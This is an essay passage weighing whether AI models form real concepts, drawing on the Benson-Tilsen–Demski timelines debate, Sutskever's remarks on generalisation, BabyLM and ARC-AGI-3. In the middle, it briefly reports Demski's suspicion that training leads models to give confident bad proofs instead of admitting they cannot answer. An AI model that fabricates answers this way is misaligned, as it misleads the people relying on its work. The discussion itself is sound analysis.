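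The bet leads Alexander to think that systems move from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and that we call it "real understanding" when the patterns are as deep as those people can match. This is close to the view that concepts and patterns differ in degree. He also reports that GPT-4o failed on a prompt combining the fox, the lipstick, the basketball and the raven with a newspaper headline. He compares the model to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, and expects systems to handle such requests when they can draw part of a picture, check the request and continue. He admits that he can't prove this, and that the comparison is awkward because the model has the request in front of it the whole time.

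### Fixed concepts or models that are too small

*Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025) is a debate between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who both worry about the dangers of advanced AI. It is mainly about how soon AI might surpass people at almost everything. Demski began by giving this at least even odds of happening by about 2030, while Benson-Tilsen thought it very unlikely. Much of their disagreement was about concepts, and they argued about whether failures like these come from something basic.

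Benson-Tilsen holds that language models have "fixed, partial concepts", which they can combine in new ways and draw conclusions from, but only within limits. A person can rework a concept when they meet a case that doesn't fit, whereas a trained model's concepts stay as they are. More training takes a great deal of data and gives a model more partial concepts, but not the ability to rework them. Benson-Tilsen contrasts this with children, who largely form the concept of a chair for themselves and then learn the word for it.

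For calendars, this would mean that a model with a partial concept of a week could lay out any ordinary month and answer questions about it, but would have trouble if the week had eight days. If we then trained it on eight-day weeks, it would still have trouble with some other change.

Demski agreed with much of the description. He had found that models could discuss category theory, a branch of mathematics, like a good textbook, but made basic mistakes when a question differed slightly from those in textbooks. Their proofs of new theorems tended to assume what they were supposed to prove. But he doubted that the cause was fundamental, and offered three other explanations.

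One reason the failures might disappear is that models are getting larger. Larger models generally learn more from the same data, so current ones may have plenty of knowledge but be too small to do much with it. Benson-Tilsen answered that progress in one direction doesn't show that continuing in that direction will reach the goal. People made carriages more powerful by adding horses, but no number of horses could have pulled a skyscraper, which took other inventions.

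Demski suspected that models gave bad proofs partly because training had taught them to answer whatever people asked instead of admitting that they couldn't. He expected that rewarding models for correct results would improve their reasoning, and that they would have to invent new abstractions as they worked to keep getting better at proofs. Benson-Tilsen replied that the most important steps in discovery are missing from the data. Mathematicians publish the finished proof and leave out the false starts and small hunches that led to it, so a model can't learn the process by imitating the result. This is a stronger objection to training on text than to rewarding correct results, because a model that tries many approaches produces its own false starts.

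The remaining explanation is that developers have had little reason to use less data. Demski cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much text as a person learns from. With changes to the design and repeated passes through the same text, some models reached the level of GPT-2. Demski argued that this should have been impossible if networks had to memorise many cases to do what people do with one general idea.

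Benson-Tilsen asked whether this just meant that the models were much worse. Demski replied that the teams had small budgets and that a larger effort might reach the level of GPT-4, but this is still a guess. GPT-2 is also a low standard for concepts, since it answered questions about weekdays no better than chance. BabyLM is good evidence that a network can learn a lot of grammar from a human amount of text, but much weaker evidence that it can learn what a child would from that text.

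They also disagreed about an experiment in which researchers trained language models on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. The models could sometimes write out the function's code. Demski took this as a small sign that models can form concepts from examples. Benson-Tilsen thought the models had only attached a new name to something they already had. Demski worried that people could keep giving this kind of reply forever, always using "creativity" to mean whatever machines can't do yet.

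Demski asked for predictions to make the disagreement testable. Benson-Tilsen named three things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years: come up on their own with many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as human mathematicians' own, do insightful science on their own, or match the models of the time with 1/300 of the training data. By the end, Demski had lowered his estimate to about 30 per cent, though he still expected models to become more inventive as they grew.

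Demski thinks models have a limited "conceptual resolution", which rises as they improve. When he wrote, image generators could draw one or two people well but still gave people in crowds impossible hands and legs. A calendar page with 31 dates also has many parts, so on this account models should be able to draw calendars correctly later than pictures with a few objects, without any separate discovery about calendars.

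### Learning from less

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, took a position close to Benson-Tilsen's in November 2025. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview published by Patel, he said that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental. He pointed out that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows much less, but doesn't make the mistakes models make. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours.

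Evolution might explain why people learn to drive quickly, since our ancestors needed good eyesight and movement for millions of years. Sutskever thinks it can't explain why people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, because these skills are too recent. He concludes that people have a better way of learning, not just a better starting point.

He compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well, and most of us would expect this second student to have the better career. He suspects that companies make the problem worse by designing training tasks that resemble the tests they want to score well on. If he is right, a model's scores can rise quickly while its work on other tasks hardly improves, which is what we would see if each fix covered only the examples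 it was made for.

Sutskever gave no measurements, and his company depends on the idea that AI needs new methods. But Han and McClelland's experiment supports his claim on a small scale, since people who learned the same few sentences as the models drew more of the right conclusions from them. His claim is about how well models generalise from each example, so a model could be worse than people at this and still do better on a task because it has had far more examples.

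### One failure at a time

Even if each fix covered only one kind of failure, the fixes might add up. When Benson-Tilsen and Demski debated in person, an audience member compared Demski's position to whack-a-mole. Demski could suggest a remedy for each shortcoming Benson-Tilsen named, but there would be others that nobody had described yet. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Demski answers that developers can fail as often as they like and try again. Benson-Tilsen replies that this would produce systems that did more and more tasks without becoming much more creative.

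They also disagree about how far this could go. Demski thinks the limit is whatever developers can test, which may be far beyond what people can do. Benson-Tilsen thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to general intelligence, because they tend to consist of short, similar tasks where success is easy to recognise.

The ARC-AGI-3 games, whose rules players have to discover for themselves, offer some evidence of improvement. With the standard software, leading models scored below 1 per cent in May 2026, and the best model scored 81 per cent in December. This progress is hard to explain if a model can't adapt what it knows to a new context.

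ARC-AGI-3 is the kind of test that Benson-Tilsen distrusts, because a program can score every game. No program can judge as reliably whether a research question is interesting or a finding is important. A model could therefore do very well on the games and still have few good ideas in work that is hard to check.

### What uneven ability implies

People's abilities are uneven too, and nobody concludes that a mathematician who can't draw a bicycle has no concepts. Doing well in one subject and badly in another is therefore weak evidence against any of the four views, though uneven performance within a single subject is more informative.

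If a concept is a rule, a system that has the rule for leaving out a leg should be able to leave out any leg. Keleher's spider suggests that ChatGPT Images 2.0 had no such rule, or couldn't apply it to left and right. However, the scores on ARC-AGI-3 make it hard to argue that networks can't work with unfamiliar rules. Supporters of the rule view might reply that the models write these rules down in symbols, but a model has to find the right rules before it can write them.

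The world-model view fits the evidence from pictures, where errors such as leaking cups and useless pedals persisted after the colours were right. If an abstract game counts as a world, progress on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that the best systems can now model such worlds quite well in text, even if their pictures don't always reflect this.

People who think concepts come in degrees can explain uneven ability as a partial grasp of a concept, but that explanation could fit any result. The view is more informative if it predicts that a system which gets better at using a concept in one task will also get better at related tasks it wasn't trained on. GPT-4o's progress on Davis's requests seems to fit this prediction, though its failures on Marcus's stage scene suggest that the improvement spread only to some related tasks.

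The competence view best explains the coffee cup error, since ChatGPT described the leak correctly and then left it out of the drawing. The category theory mistakes Demski found were in text answers, so the view's supporters would need to name an obstacle other than drawing. One candidate is Demski's suggestion that training rewards models for giving an answer, even a poor one. Developers could test this by changing what they reward.

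Calendars are easy to check, because a short program can work out where every date belongs. A company that wanted perfect calendars could generate all 28 month layouts in thousands of styles and train on them. Its next model might then draw December 2026 correctly without generalising any better. We would learn more by checking whether it had also improved at sudoku grids, seating plans and months with eight-day weeks.
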